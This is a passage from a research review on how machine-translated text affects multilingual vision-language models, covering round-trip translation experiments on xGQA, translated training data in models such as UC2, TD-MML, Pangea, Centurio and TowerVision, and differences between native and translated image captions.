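The benefit also shrinks as the test translations improve. The best round-trip training set adds 3.73 points on questions translated by the small M2M model, 1.90 on those translated by the large NLLB model and 1.26 on those translated by Google Translate. A developer with a better translation system than the Google Translate of 2022 would probably gain less than 1.26 points.

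The researchers varied the pivot language to test whether the traces of a particular source language matter, as they did for Koppel and Ordan's classifiers. They made training questions by round-trip translation through each of the seven languages, and translated both training and test questions with the large NLLB model. For German, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese and Russian test questions, models did best when the pivot was the same language. On the Portuguese questions, models scored 55.02 percent with a Portuguese pivot and 54.10 percent with the next best pivot.

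Bengali scored almost the same with its own pivot (52.46 percent) as with a German one (52.47 percent). Mandarin is the real exception, because a Mandarin pivot gave the worst results in every language, including Mandarin itself. Its average was 48.88 percent, below the 50.62 percent that models trained on original questions reached on test questions translated by the same system. The most likely reason is that NLLB translated poorly into or out of Mandarin, since training on bad translations can lower scores more than matching the origin of the training and test questions raises them.

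### Smaller tests outside the main comparison

The researchers also tested the twelve models on MaXM, whose questions do not come from GQA's templates. They could use only questions answered "yes" or "no", because many of MaXM's other answers are missing from GQA's list. That left 52 to 82 questions per language. Training on round-trip questions raised the average in every language except Romanian, and the overall average rose from 62.6 to 63.7 percent.

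The result is much less clear when the models are considered separately. Six of the twelve did worse after round-trip training, and most of the overall rise comes from LXMERT and VisualBERT, which gained about five points each. A single question changes the score in each language by more than a point, so these results are consistent with the gain on xGQA but hardly confirm it.

When a model is not fine-tuned on GQA, the questions it was trained on are unknown. The researchers gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with vision 300 yes-or-no questions in each language. It averaged 63.43 percent when it read the questions directly in the seven languages and 58.28 percent when it read Google's English translations. On the original English questions it scored 60.67 percent. Comparing the two English scores is the fairest test of whether the text's origin matters, but with 300 questions, their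 2.4-point gap could easily be chance. In a separate example, the model judged whether "Two sad men climbing on a wooden scaffold" was true of a picture. It correctly answered "maybe", but changed its answer to "no" when the translation used "scaffolding".

A test on captions shows that the origin of reference texts can matter as well. The researchers machine-translated English captions generated by BLIP-2 into six languages and scored them against reference captions in those languages. On CIDEr, a score based on shared word sequences, the captions averaged 0.26 against human-written references and 0.375 against the same references after machine translation into another language and back. The scored captions were identical in both cases, so the higher score reflects only a closer match between two machine-translated texts.

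### Translation or paraphrase?

GQA's 524 sentence patterns average roughly 1,800 training questions each. A model can learn to depend on such regular phrasing, and UC2 seems to have done so when it answered "living room" to a question about where the sofa is. Round-trip translation breaks up the patterns, especially because NLLB chose some of its German words at random. Training on the round-trip translations may therefore have the same effect as training on paraphrases, but *Translation Deserves Better* does not include human paraphrases as a control.

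The pivot experiment gives the best evidence against a pure paraphrase explanation, because general practice with rewording should not help most when the pivot matches the language of the test. But the added benefit of a matching pivot is small, at 0.2 to 0.9 points over the next best pivot in the five languages where the matching one did best. Every pivot except Mandarin raised the average by 1.3 to 2.1 points over training on original questions, whatever the language of the test. Much of the gain could therefore come from a general tolerance to rewording, and a smaller part from the traces of one language.

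The test questions also began as templates, so even after two translations they may stay closer to GQA's phrasing than a translated question originally written by a Korean speaker. Models trained on templates would then score higher on xGQA than on real Korean questions, and the study would understate the loss for actual users.

The gain is also modest in practice. An extra 1.32 points means about 166 more correct answers out of 12,578 questions in each language. The models trained on round-trip questions still score 3.77 points lower on Google's translations than models trained and tested on original English.

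### How current models react to rewording

Large models trained on many kinds of text should depend less on GQA's templates. Recent studies mostly test whether rephrasing a question changes these models' answers. This measures their sensitivity to wording, but not whether translation affects them differently from other rephrasing.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested both rephrasing and translation on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A small language model wrote ten English rephrasings of each question and translated the question into eleven languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every rephrasing for 67 percent of the questions, and the same answer in every language for 61 percent. Translation changes the language and can add errors, yet it made this model's answers vary on only slightly more questions than rephrasing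 in English did. Both figures may exaggerate the instability, because a small model made the variants and one bad variant is enough to count a question as unstable.

Some kinds of rewording change a model's answers more often than others. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 paraphrases, and used a language model to discard those that changed the meaning. Depending on the model tested, between 3 and 37 percent of the paraphrases changed a yes-or-no answer. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6 to 8 percent of answers. Rephrasing "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar form changed 25 to 35 percent. Google's translations from Korean often alter the form of a question similarly, so changes in grammar may do more harm than changes in vocabulary.

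On 500 questions chosen because they had already made many models change their answers, GPT-5-mini changed 19.3 percent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8 percent. Their rates on ordinary questions are presumably lower. A low rate isn't always a good sign. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was more consistent than its smaller version, but it gave the same answer to 85 percent of questions when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a gray rectangle.

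Other tests confirm that sensitivity to wording varies by model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asks for the color of an object in eight ways. On average, Qwen2-VL-72B's answers matched its answer to the plainest version 93 percent of the time. InternVL-26B's matched only 80 percent of the time, and it did especially badly when the question began with "Can you tell me". *PARC* (2025) reports that models from the same family tend to be similarly sensitive, possibly because of their training data. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the questions raised one model's score and lowered another's.

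### Translated questions and newer models

The closest recent counterpart to the round-trip experiment uses only text. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) had a language model translate existing Chinese versions of exam and reading questions from two English test sets back into English. Three GPT models scored 2.2 points lower on the back-translated questions than on the originals (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without GPT-5.4-mini, whose answers the scoring program often could not read, the loss was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Ordinary paraphrasing causes a similar loss. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 73.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 56.6 to 55.8.

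Lin and colleagues also had a language model rewrite translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese without changing the content or answer options. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions chosen beforehand for their strong traces of translation and fell by 1.5 points on those with few traces. These figures again exclude a model whose answers were hard to read. An average over all questions can therefore hide a large effect on the most awkward translations, though some of the gain may come from making unclear questions clearer.

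For models that reason at length, machine translation appears to reduce accuracy no more than human translation does. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) compares official human translations with Google Translate versions of 25 text questions from an international school test in 43 languages. GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5 percent on the human translations and 90.1 percent on the machine translations, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models averaged 92.3 and 92.8 percent. Almost all the official versions are themselves translations, so the comparison does not cover original text, and 25 questions are too few to detect a small effect.

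*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real use because its questions were written in Vietnamese and need a picture to answer. Most come from national school-leaving and driving exams. The researchers translated 210 of the questions into English, including the words inside the pictures, and native speakers checked the results. Five commercial models averaged 78.09 percent correct in Vietnamese and 75.62 percent in English. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, answered eight fewer questions correctly in English, falling from 92.38 to 88.57 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered four more correctly.

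This loss need not come from translation artifacts. Dang and colleagues point to Vietnamese terms in traffic law, geography and chemistry that have no exact English equivalent, so even a checked translation may lose some meaning. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports text-only results that fit this explanation. Translating questions into English helped most models on general topics, but on topics specific to one language, models generally did better with the original wording. The models may also read Vietnamese well enough that translation helps little. Translating the questions into English and back into Vietnamese would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment does not include this test.

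## Vision-language models trained on translated data

In the experiments on visual questions, most models learned from English and then received translated questions. In translate-train, the model instead learns from the translated text. Developers usually have little other training data in the target language, so the published experiments mostly compare translated data with English data. They measure how much translations help, but not whether text originally written in the target language would have helped more.

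### Captions in six languages

In *UC2*, Zhou et al. (2021) built what they describe as the first large training set of image captions in several languages. They used Microsoft's translation service to translate the English captions of 3.3 million Conceptual Captions images into German, French, Czech, Japanese and Chinese.

UC2's pretraining consists of four exercises. The model predicts hidden words in a caption, decides whether a caption belongs to a picture, and names the object in a hidden part of a picture. In the fourth exercise, visual translation language modeling, it receives a picture, the English caption and one translation, with words hidden in both captions:

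loss = −ln P( hidden words in both captions | remaining words in both captions, picture )

A model can fill in the missing English word "dog" without using the picture if the German caption still contains *Hund*. Zhou and colleagues therefore hid matching words in both languages at once.

After fine-tuning on English captions alone, UC2 averaged 78.0 on image-text retrieval over seven test sets. The score averages how often the right item ranks among the first one, five or ten results. M3P, an earlier model that relied on English captions to connect pictures with other languages, averaged 60.7. But an English-only model reached 84.1 when the test captions were machine-translated into English, and UC2 beat that only after fine-tuning on captions in all the languages (86.2).

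Comparing two versions of UC2 better isolates the effect of the translated captions. One version learned from pictures paired with captions in all six languages. The other learned from pictures with English captions and, separately, from pairs of captions in two different languages, without pictures. After fine-tuning in all languages, the first averaged 85.3 and the second 84.2. The first version scored 2.2 points higher in Czech and 1.7 higher in French, where the fine-tuning data have one caption per picture. It showed no gain in Japanese, which has about five captions per picture. Pairing translated captions with pictures therefore helped most where fine-tuning captions were scarce.

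### Translated questions and statements

In *Multilingual Multimodal Learning with Machine Translated Text*, Qiu, Oneață and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the 20 languages of the IGLUE benchmark and also applied it to fine-tuning. They started with xUNITER, an encoder pretrained on English captions and multilingual Wikipedia text. They used M2M-100 to translate GQA's training questions into the other seven xGQA languages, and the English NLVR2 statements into the five MaRVL languages. They then fine-tuned one copy of xUNITER on English alone and another on English plus the translations.

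| Test | Language | Accuracy after English training | Accuracy after English and translated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGQA | Bengali | 10.8 | 41.8 |
| xGQA | German | 34.8 | 46.5 |
| xGQA | Indonesian | 33.7 | 45.7 |
| xGQA | Korean | 12.1 | 44.8 |
| xGQA | Mandarin | 19.6 | 45.7 |
| xGQA | Portuguese | 22.1 | 46.8 |
| xGQA | Russian | 18.8 | 46.2 |
| xGQA | Average of these seven | 21.7 | 45.3 |
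| xGQA | English | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| MaRVL | Indonesian | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| MaRVL | Mandarin | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| MaRVL | Swahili | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| MaRVL | Tamil | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| MaRVL | Turkish | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| MaRVL | Average of these five | 54.6 | 61.0 |
| MaRVL | English | 71.6 | 67.9 |

The xGQA gains are very large, but xGQA's non-English questions are human translations, so some of the gain could come from training and testing on translated text. This explanation does not apply to MaRVL, whose sentences are original. Its average rose from 4.6 to 11.0 points above chance. The sizes of the two gains cannot be compared, because guessing scores close to zero on xGQA and MaRVL also has unfamiliar pictures and concepts.

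Answers also became more alike across languages. In one example from a related model, the question is what covers a man who is wearing jeans, and the reference answer is "jacket". After English-only fine-tuning, the model gave a different answer in each of the eight languages, including "towel" in English, "suitcase" in Portuguese and the correct "jacket" in German. After fine-tuning on translations, it gave the same wrong answer, "umbrella", in all eight.

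### Why English accuracy fell

Accuracy on English fell by 6.7 points on xGQA and 3.6 on MaRVL's English counterpart. The translations may not be the cause, because the models also trained on less English. Qiu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly equal, so adding languages reduced the amount of training on English. The English-only copy went through the GQA questions five times, while the other copy went through all eight language versions, including English, once. For the MaRVL task, passes through the English statements fell from 20 to 3.

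The English training text in the mixture and the English test questions were both untranslated, so they did not differ in origin. Artifacts in the other languages could still have affected the model's English, since all the languages share the same parameters, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of training on less English.

A second result from the same study suggests that practice on English questions matters more. Qiu and colleagues pretrained another model mostly on translated captions and then fine-tuned it on English questions alone. It scored 53.6 percent on English xGQA, only 1.2 points below xUNITER. Pretraining mostly on translated text therefore did little harm to English question answering when all the fine-tuning questions were in English.

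### Translated captions and translated task data together

For the second model, TD-MML (Translated Data for Multilingual Multimodal Learning), Qiu and colleagues translated 2.77 million English captions from Conceptual Captions into the 19 non-English IGLUE languages. After they discarded some faulty translations, 52 million sentences remained, including the English ones. TD-MML's training tasks are similar to UC2's. The model predicts hidden words, labels hidden parts of the picture, matches captions with pictures, and fills gaps in an English caption and its translation together. For the matching task, each caption's language is chosen at random from the 20.

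The next table compares models fine-tuned only on English task data. The scores are averages over the other languages. For retrieval, they measure how often the right item ranked first.

| Test | Text outside English | xUNITER | UC2 | TD-MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVNLI | Human translation | 58.48 | 62.05 | 64.84 |
| xGQA | Human translation | 21.72 | 29.35 | 35.95 |
| MaRVL | Original | 54.59 | 57.28 | 59.67 |
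| xFlickr&CO, finding the image | Original, except Japanese | 14.04 | 20.31 | 21.30 |
| xFlickr&CO, finding the caption | Original, except Japanese | 13.51 | 17.89 | 26.35 |
| WIT, finding the image | Mixed | 8.72 | 7.83 | 9.76 |
| WIT, finding the caption | Mixed | 9.81 | 9.09 | 10.35 |

xFlickr&CO allows a rough check on whether translated pretraining favors translated test text, because its Japanese captions are human translations and the captions in the other six languages are original. In finding the caption, TD-MML's advantage over xUNITER is 13.1 points in Japanese and between 8.8 and 15.2 points in the others. Japanese does not stand out in finding the image either. With one translated language, this is thin evidence, but there is no sign of a special advantage on translations.

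TD-MML was trained on more languages than UC2 but did worse at image retrieval in German, Japanese and Mandarin, all of which UC2's five translations covered. UC2 led by between 6 and 9 points in these languages. In Turkish, which UC2's captions did not cover, TD-MML scored 19.75 and UC2 scored 7.15. The two models also used different translation systems, so language coverage may not be the only reason for these differences.

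Since translated captions and translated task data each helped, one might expect the two together to help more. They barely did.

| Test | Pretraining | English fine-tuning | English and translated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRVL | xUNITER (English captions) | 54.59 | 61.01 |
| MaRVL | TD-MML (translated captions) | 59.67 | 61.60 |
| xGQA | xUNITER (English captions) | 21.70 | 45.33 |
| xGQA | TD-MML (translated captions) | 35.95 | 44.86 |

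Qiu and colleagues suggest that captions and translated questions both teach a model to connect words in each language with pictures, so a model trained on hundreds of thousands of translated questions per language no longer needs to have learned the connection from captions. The English results fit this explanation, since TD-MML had no advantage over xUNITER in English, where both models had plenty of task data.

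xGQA scores also had little room left to improve. If the two gains had added up, the average would have been almost 60 percent, higher than either model scored in English. After translated fine-tuning, xUNITER's average in the other languages was within three points of its English score.

### A few careful translations or many automatic ones

Developers with a small budget could pay people for a few good examples instead of machine-translating a large set. Qiu and colleagues tested this on xGQA by fine-tuning the models on English and then on the small training sets in each language, which cover 1 to 48 images. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, but even with all 48 images it did not exceed the accuracy reached with machine-translated GQA on any of the five question types. The gap varied by type, as yes-or-no questions have few plausible answers and were easier to learn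 from a handful of examples than open questions such as what an object is.

The experiment compared at most 1,490 questions per language with 943,000 machine-translated ones. The paper calls the smaller sets "human-authored", but they are human translations of GQA's template questions. The experiment therefore shows that a very large number of machine translations can be more useful than a small number of careful human ones. It does not compare either with questions that native speakers wrote themselves.

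### What newer models learn from

UC2 and TD-MML are early encoder models. For newer models built on large language models, developers have translated instructions and conversations as well as captions. Three open models from 2024 and 2025 come with detailed accounts of their training data.

Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pangea*, assembled six million training examples in 39 languages. They first tried translating with NLLB but found that it mishandled complex instructions, such as by failing to recognize programming keywords, so they switched to the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also had Gemini write captions and questions for about a million pictures tied to particular countries, with each caption in the local language. These captions add content that English captions lack, but Valentini and colleagues found that text Gemini writes directly can still resemble a translation.

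*Centurio* covers 100 languages and uses NLLB throughout, because no other source provides comparable data in so many languages. *TowerVision*, by Viveiros and colleagues, uses far fewer translations of its own and takes most of its other multilingual examples from existing collections about local culture.

| Model | Languages | Training examples | Translated part | Translation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
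| Pangea | 39 | 6 million | Most of the 60 percent outside English, apart from 1.5 million examples on local culture and some existing data sets | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Centurio | 100 | 0.77 million in the main experiments | Half of the data, except pictures containing text | NLLB |
| TowerVision | 20, counting dialects | About 5 million for the image model | 367,779 captions, or about 7 percent, plus any translations in data taken from Pangea | Tower |

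As of late 2026, the language models inside all three are several generations old. The role of translated text in training some of their strongest competitors is unknown. According to *Centurio*, the developers of Qwen2-VL and InternVL 2.5 gave no details of their training mixtures.

### Changing the share of translated text

*Centurio* reports the most systematic experiments. It keeps the number of fine-tuning examples fixed and varies how many are in English, dividing the rest equally among 99 languages. It groups the test languages into five tiers by how much data exists for them, from the least in tier 1 (such as Maori and Telugu) to the most in tier 5 (such as German and Chinese). The scores are averages over up to 13 tasks, and the selection of tasks differs by tier, so the columns are not comparable with one another.

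| Share of English | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.4 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 28.5 | 53.6 |
| 90% | 15.9 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 18.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| 50% | 19.3 | 32.6 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| 25% | 19.7 | 35.5 | 29.9 | 27.9 | 33.0 | 50.3 |
| 10% | 18.1 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 50.1 |
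| 1% | 19.1 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 48.9 |

In tier 5, replacing a tenth of the English examples with translations raised the average by 5.6 points, which was most of the benefit from translated text. Raising the translated share above half lowered scores in the languages with the most data. The drop could come from harm caused by the translated text, but it could equally come from having fewer clean English examples to learn the tasks from.

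Much of the early benefit of translated data comes from teaching the model to answer in the right language. A model trained only on English wrote captions in the requested language 6.2 percent of the time in tier 5, and even less often in the other tiers. With half the data translated into 99 languages, the figure was 98.2 percent in tier 5 and 72.9 percent in tier 1. Without the tasks that require an answer in the user's language, the tier 5 gain disappeared (42.9 percent with English training and 42.7 with the mixture), but scores still rose from 33.0 to 36.1 in tier 1 and from 36.3 to 39.1 in tier 3. The translations therefore mainly taught the model which language to answer in for tier 5 languages such as German and Chinese, while also improving its understanding of languages with less data somewhat.

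In Centurio, English accuracy was only a point lower with half the training data translated than with English-only training, but it fell clearly when English became rare. English was one of eight languages in TD-MML's fine-tuning on xGQA. Centurio's results are therefore consistent with too little English causing most of the fall in English accuracy that Qiu and colleagues observed.

Yue and colleagues found a similar optimum when they varied the proportion of English in a set of 500,000 examples in English and 17 other languages. Average performance in the other languages peaked at 38.7 percent when 40 percent of the examples were English. It was lower with no English, even though the model then had more examples in the test languages, and it dropped sharply when all the data were English.

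### Adding translations at different stages

Pretraining results are less consistent. In *Centurio*, replacing half of the English pretraining captions with translations raised the tier 2 average from 33.3 to 39.5 and the tier 1 average from 19.3 to 22.8. Tier 5 gained 1.2 points and English lost 0.3.

Viveiros and colleagues instead found that adding translated captions slightly lowered performance outside English. TowerVision's first training stage adjusts only the projector, the small component that converts image vectors into a form the language model can use. For this stage, they trained one version on 702,205 English captions and another on the same captions plus the 367,779 translations. The rest of the training was identical. On ALM-Bench, a test of cultural knowledge, adding the translations lowered the average score outside English from 81.1 to 79.3 percent for the model with two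 billion parameters and from 85.2 to 84.1 percent for the one with nine billion.

The two results need not conflict. Centurio's language model was updated during pretraining, so it could get better at the languages. TowerVision's language model was frozen at this stage and already strong in the relevant languages, and both versions of TowerVision were later trained on the translated captions. The small losses could also be due to chance.

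TowerVision's video version provides a cleaner test. Viveiros and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on English video descriptions and questions, and another on the same text with half of it machine-translated, so the videos and the content stayed the same. The table gives each copy's accuracy on a video question-answering test for the languages that the translations covered.

| Language | English only | Half translated |
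|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| Chinese | 26.7 | 35.9 |
| French | 42.3 | 39.6 |
| German | 34.8 | 39.7 |
| Hindi | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Japanese | 27.7 | 34.1 |
| Russian | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Spanish | 37.8 | 37.4 |

Scores rose in five of the seven other languages, and halving the amount of English data barely lowered the English score. French and Spanish, which had the highest scores after English-only training, did not improve. The translations may have done some harm in French, where the score fell by 2.7 points, but a single drop of that size is weak evidence.

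Two of TowerVision's larger gains are harder to attribute to translation. Adding all the multilingual data to fine-tuning raised the smaller model's ALM-Bench average outside English from 67.1 to 81.1 percent, but also its English score from 69.3 to 77.1. The added data include hundreds of thousands of questions about local culture, which ALM-Bench tests. Viveiros and colleagues also doubled the number of languages from 10 to 20 without enlarging the data set. The smaller model gained 15.8 points in English, which the extra languages alone can hardly explain. In the larger model, the original ten languages gained only 1.1 points on average, while the added ones gained about eight.

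### Results on text by native speakers

MaRVL and CVQA contain text originally written in languages other than English, so if training on translated data does serious harm, it should show in models' scores on these benchmarks. *Centurio* reports results for several models tested under the same conditions. The MaRVL and xGQA results exclude English.

| Model | MaRVL | CVQA | xGQA |
|---|---|---|---|
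| Centurio (Qwen version) | 81.7 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
| Centurio (Aya version) | 77.9 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Pangea | 70.5 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 63.3 | 48.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 60.2 | 37.6 | 49.3 |

Models trained on large amounts of translated text do well on original text here. Their lead on MaRVL should be interpreted with some caution, because the training data for both Centurio and Pangea include NLVR2, the English data set with the same task. The scores also depend heavily on the evaluation method. Yue and colleagues report 79.0 percent on MaRVL for Pangea, 8.5 points more than *Centurio* reports for the same model. That difference is larger than most estimates of the effect of translation artifacts.

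Pangea's lower score than Llama 3.2 11B on CVQA is more likely due to local knowledge or Pangea's smaller size than to translated training data. Outside English, Pangea beat Llama by 14.8 points on xGQA, where the questions are translations, but scored 4.2 points lower on CVQA, where they are original. Pangea was also 5.8 points behind on the English versions of the CVQA questions, so its disadvantage was no greater on the original wording.

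Centurio's training helps most in languages with the least data. Averaged over 14 tasks, its Qwen version scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2-VL 7B in tier 1 (the lowest-resource languages) and 2.9 points higher in tier 5 (the highest-resource). These are differences between whole systems, so they reflect more than the use of translated text.

Translated data also helped CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual CLIP on machine-translated data improved it overall. On XVNLI and MaRVL, using a multilingual model directly worked better than translating the text into English for an English-centric model. The paper describes both test sets as native, but this is true only of MaRVL.

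### The comparison that would show harm

Translation may still hurt performance despite all these gains. A model can improve greatly because it now has Korean training data, and still do worse than it would have with the same amount of data originally written in Korean.

To measure that loss, researchers would need a large set of questions that Korean speakers wrote about pictures. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on these questions and another on the same questions machine-translated into English and back into Korean. The pictures, the answers and the number of training steps would stay the same, and Korean speakers would check which translations kept their meaning. Both copies would then answer new questions by Korean speakers. In the notation of the two-by-two test:

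harm on native input = A(O, O) − A(M, O)

Testing both copies on round-trip Korean as well would complete the two-by-two test. A third copy, trained only on English, would show how much of the benefit remains.

The published experiments on UC2, TD-MML, Pangea, Centurio and TowerVision do not include this comparison. They compare training on translated text with training on English text, on a different mixture or on a different number of languages. Qiu and colleagues warn that a model may adapt to translationese, and that only test data free of translations can reveal this. *Centurio* says that translated training data may worsen the text a model generates in ways the paper's tests do not adequately measure, and calls for evaluations to quantify the effect.

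*Translation Deserves Better* includes both scores for English. Training on round-trip questions lowered accuracy on GQA's original questions by 1.8 points, much less than the 6.4 points that translated data added on MaRVL. But GQA's questions came from templates, and NLLB translates between German and English better than between most pairs of languages, so the loss could be larger in Bengali or Swahili.

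Buettner and Kovashka come closer to the full comparison, but only for retrieval in German. They trained models on captions by German speakers, on human translations of English captions, and on machine translations, then tested them on captions written independently by German speakers. The German speakers also chose what to mention, so a difference in results between original and translated captions reflects both wording and missing content.

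Japanese, at least, has enough original questions for the full test. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned UC2 on a question-answering set that contains 793,000 questions with answers, collected in Japanese for 99,000 pictures. Translating these questions into English and back would provide the second training set.

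## Captions by native speakers and captions translated from English

A picture can have many correct captions, because the writer chooses which objects to mention, how specifically to name them and which details to leave out. A translation keeps these choices, so a model trained on German captions translated from English learns to describe pictures in German as an English speaker would.

Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, discuss a photograph of the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch writers recognized it. English-speaking writers called it "a yellow truck", "a strange looking wood trailer" and "an unusual looking vehicle". These phrases translate easily into Dutch, but the translations would not teach a model the Dutch word for a street organ. The same problem occurs in the other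 direction. Three of five American writers described a gathering outside a stadium as tailgating (a party in the parking lot before a game), for which Dutch and German have no word.

### What people mention in different languages

Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared Dutch, English and German descriptions of 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions per photograph in each language. They picked their examples of differences between the languages after looking through all the photographs, so the examples do not show how common those differences are. The descriptions were also alike in many respects. For instance, writers in all three languages mentioned ethnicity much more often for non-white people than for white people.

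The clearest differences depended on what the writers knew, and so reflected their countries as much as their languages. For each of the seven photographs of American football, at least one Dutch writer mistook the game for rugby. For each of the three photographs of rugby, at least one American writer called the game soccer or football.

In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) studied captions in 31 languages from XM3600, a set of 3,600 pictures from around the world that people captioned separately in each language. They machine-translated the captions into English so that one program could identify the objects, then calculated how often captions mentioned each kind of object when it was visible. On average, captions mentioned visible animals, food and people 66 to 69 percent of the time, and jewelry only 7 percent. Languages differed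 most in how often captions mentioned the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background. Languages spoken near each other tended to be more alike, but the correlation was weak (0.34).

XM3600 had only two writers per language, so an apparent difference between languages may be a difference between a few people. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese more closely, using about 120,000 pictures from MS-COCO. Each picture has about five English captions and five Japanese ones. Roughly 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions without translating.

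| Kind of object | Language that mentions it more | How many times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | English | 2.06 |
| Kitchen utensils | English | 1.43 |
| Buildings | English | 1.42 |
| Furniture | English | 1.39 |
| Clothing | Japanese | 2.09 |
| Body parts | Japanese | 1.51 |
| Mountains | Japanese | 1.42 |

The instructions may explain some of this, because the English writers had to leave out unimportant details and the Japanese writers didn't. But clothing also had the highest Japanese-to-English ratio in XM3600, where writers in all languages had the same instructions.

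Buettner and Kovashka found that English captions mentioned shirts more than twice as often as German captions of the same photographs, while German captions mentioned tables 37 percent more often. English captions also contained about 50 percent more object nouns overall. Much of that difference is probably due to length, since van Miltenburg and colleagues counted an average of 12.5 words in English descriptions and 8.8 in German ones. Length cannot explain why German captions mention tables more often. Since Japanese captions mention clothing more often than English ones and German captions mention it less often, no single adjustment would make English captions resemble those in other languages.

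Counts of individual words are less reliable, because researchers usually translate the captions into English before counting. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) found "bread" 2.8 times as often in Japanese captions as in English ones. Some of the Japanese captions had "bread with meat" where an English speaker would write "sandwich". They warn that translation may explain some differences, such as "sofa" in one set and "couch" in the other.

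Individual differences between writers can also make languages look more different than they are. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compared sets of XM3600 captions in one language with sets in three languages. The three-language sets mentioned 46.0 percent more objects on average, but they also came from more writers, whose captions would differ somewhat even if they all spoke the same language.

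In a smaller study, Ye and colleagues asked ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan to caption 30 pictures. Combining English with Japanese captions added only 8.4 percent more objects than combining English captions with other English ones. This figure is probably closer to the effect of language and culture, although 20 people and 30 pictures are too few for a precise estimate.

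### Effects on retrieval

Many retrieval models are image-text encoders like CLIP, which turn each picture and each caption into a vector and compare the two. During training, such a model receives a batch of N pictures with their captions and learns to give the matching pairs the highest scores:

loss = −(1/N) × Σₖ ln( exp(s(tₖ, vₖ)) / Σₙ exp(s(tₙ, vₖ)) )

Here s(tₖ, vₖ) is the similarity between caption k and picture k, and the lower sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. A detail that no caption mentions cannot help the model lower this loss, so the model is unlikely to learn it. If English captions seldom mention sunglasses, a model trained on their translations will not learn much about sunglasses.

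Buettner and Kovashka fine-tuned mCLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP, for German retrieval on 9,666 photographs with one caption each, then tested it on 10,668 other photographs captioned by German speakers. Mean recall, also used in the tests of UC2, is the average of how often the right item ranks in the top one, top five and top ten results.

| Captions used for fine-tuning | Mean recall |
|---|---|
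| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| English, machine-translated into German | 33.4 |
| English, translated into German by professionals | 36.8 |
| German, written by native speakers | 38.4 |

Machine-translated captions gave almost two-thirds of the improvement that native captions gave, falling 5.0 points short. Professional translations of the same English captions closed 3.4 points of that gap. Both sets of translations have the same content, so the 3.4-point difference must come from translation errors and machine-translated wording.

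Buettner and Kovashka attribute the last 1.6 points to differences in what English and German speakers notice. That is plausible, but professional translation also affects wording. The native captions for training and testing also came from the same group of 185 people, which may have given the model trained on them an advantage.

Poor translation may have widened the gap between models trained on machine-translated captions and those trained on native ones. The translation program in this experiment stopped after 40 tokens. In their 2025 study, Buettner and colleagues raised the limit to 200 and found that the translations improved significantly. In German, the model trained on machine translations then scored 37.4, only 1.4 points below the model trained on native captions, which scored 38.8. The researchers had also changed the training settings, so better translation may not be the only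 reason the gap was this small.

The gap was much larger in Japanese, with 38.5 for machine translations and 44.7 for native captions. This may be because Japanese speakers differ more from English speakers than German speakers do in what they choose to mention. But the Japanese experiment also used a different translation program and 73,117 training photographs instead of 9,666. Professional Japanese translations of the same English captions would help show how much of the gap comes from what the captions mention.

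Buettner and colleagues also collected the searches in which only the model trained on native captions ranked the right item in the top ten. In searches for a caption to match a picture, this happened 1,409 times in Japanese and 994 times in German, out of 10,668 searches in each language. They treat these as cases in which differences in perception matter. However, the overall scores imply that the reverse happened, with only the model trained on translations succeeding, in roughly 670 Japanese and 790 German searches. Most of the German cases could therefore be ordinary disagreement between two trained models, while the advantage of native captions is clear in Japanese.

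### Effects on captioning

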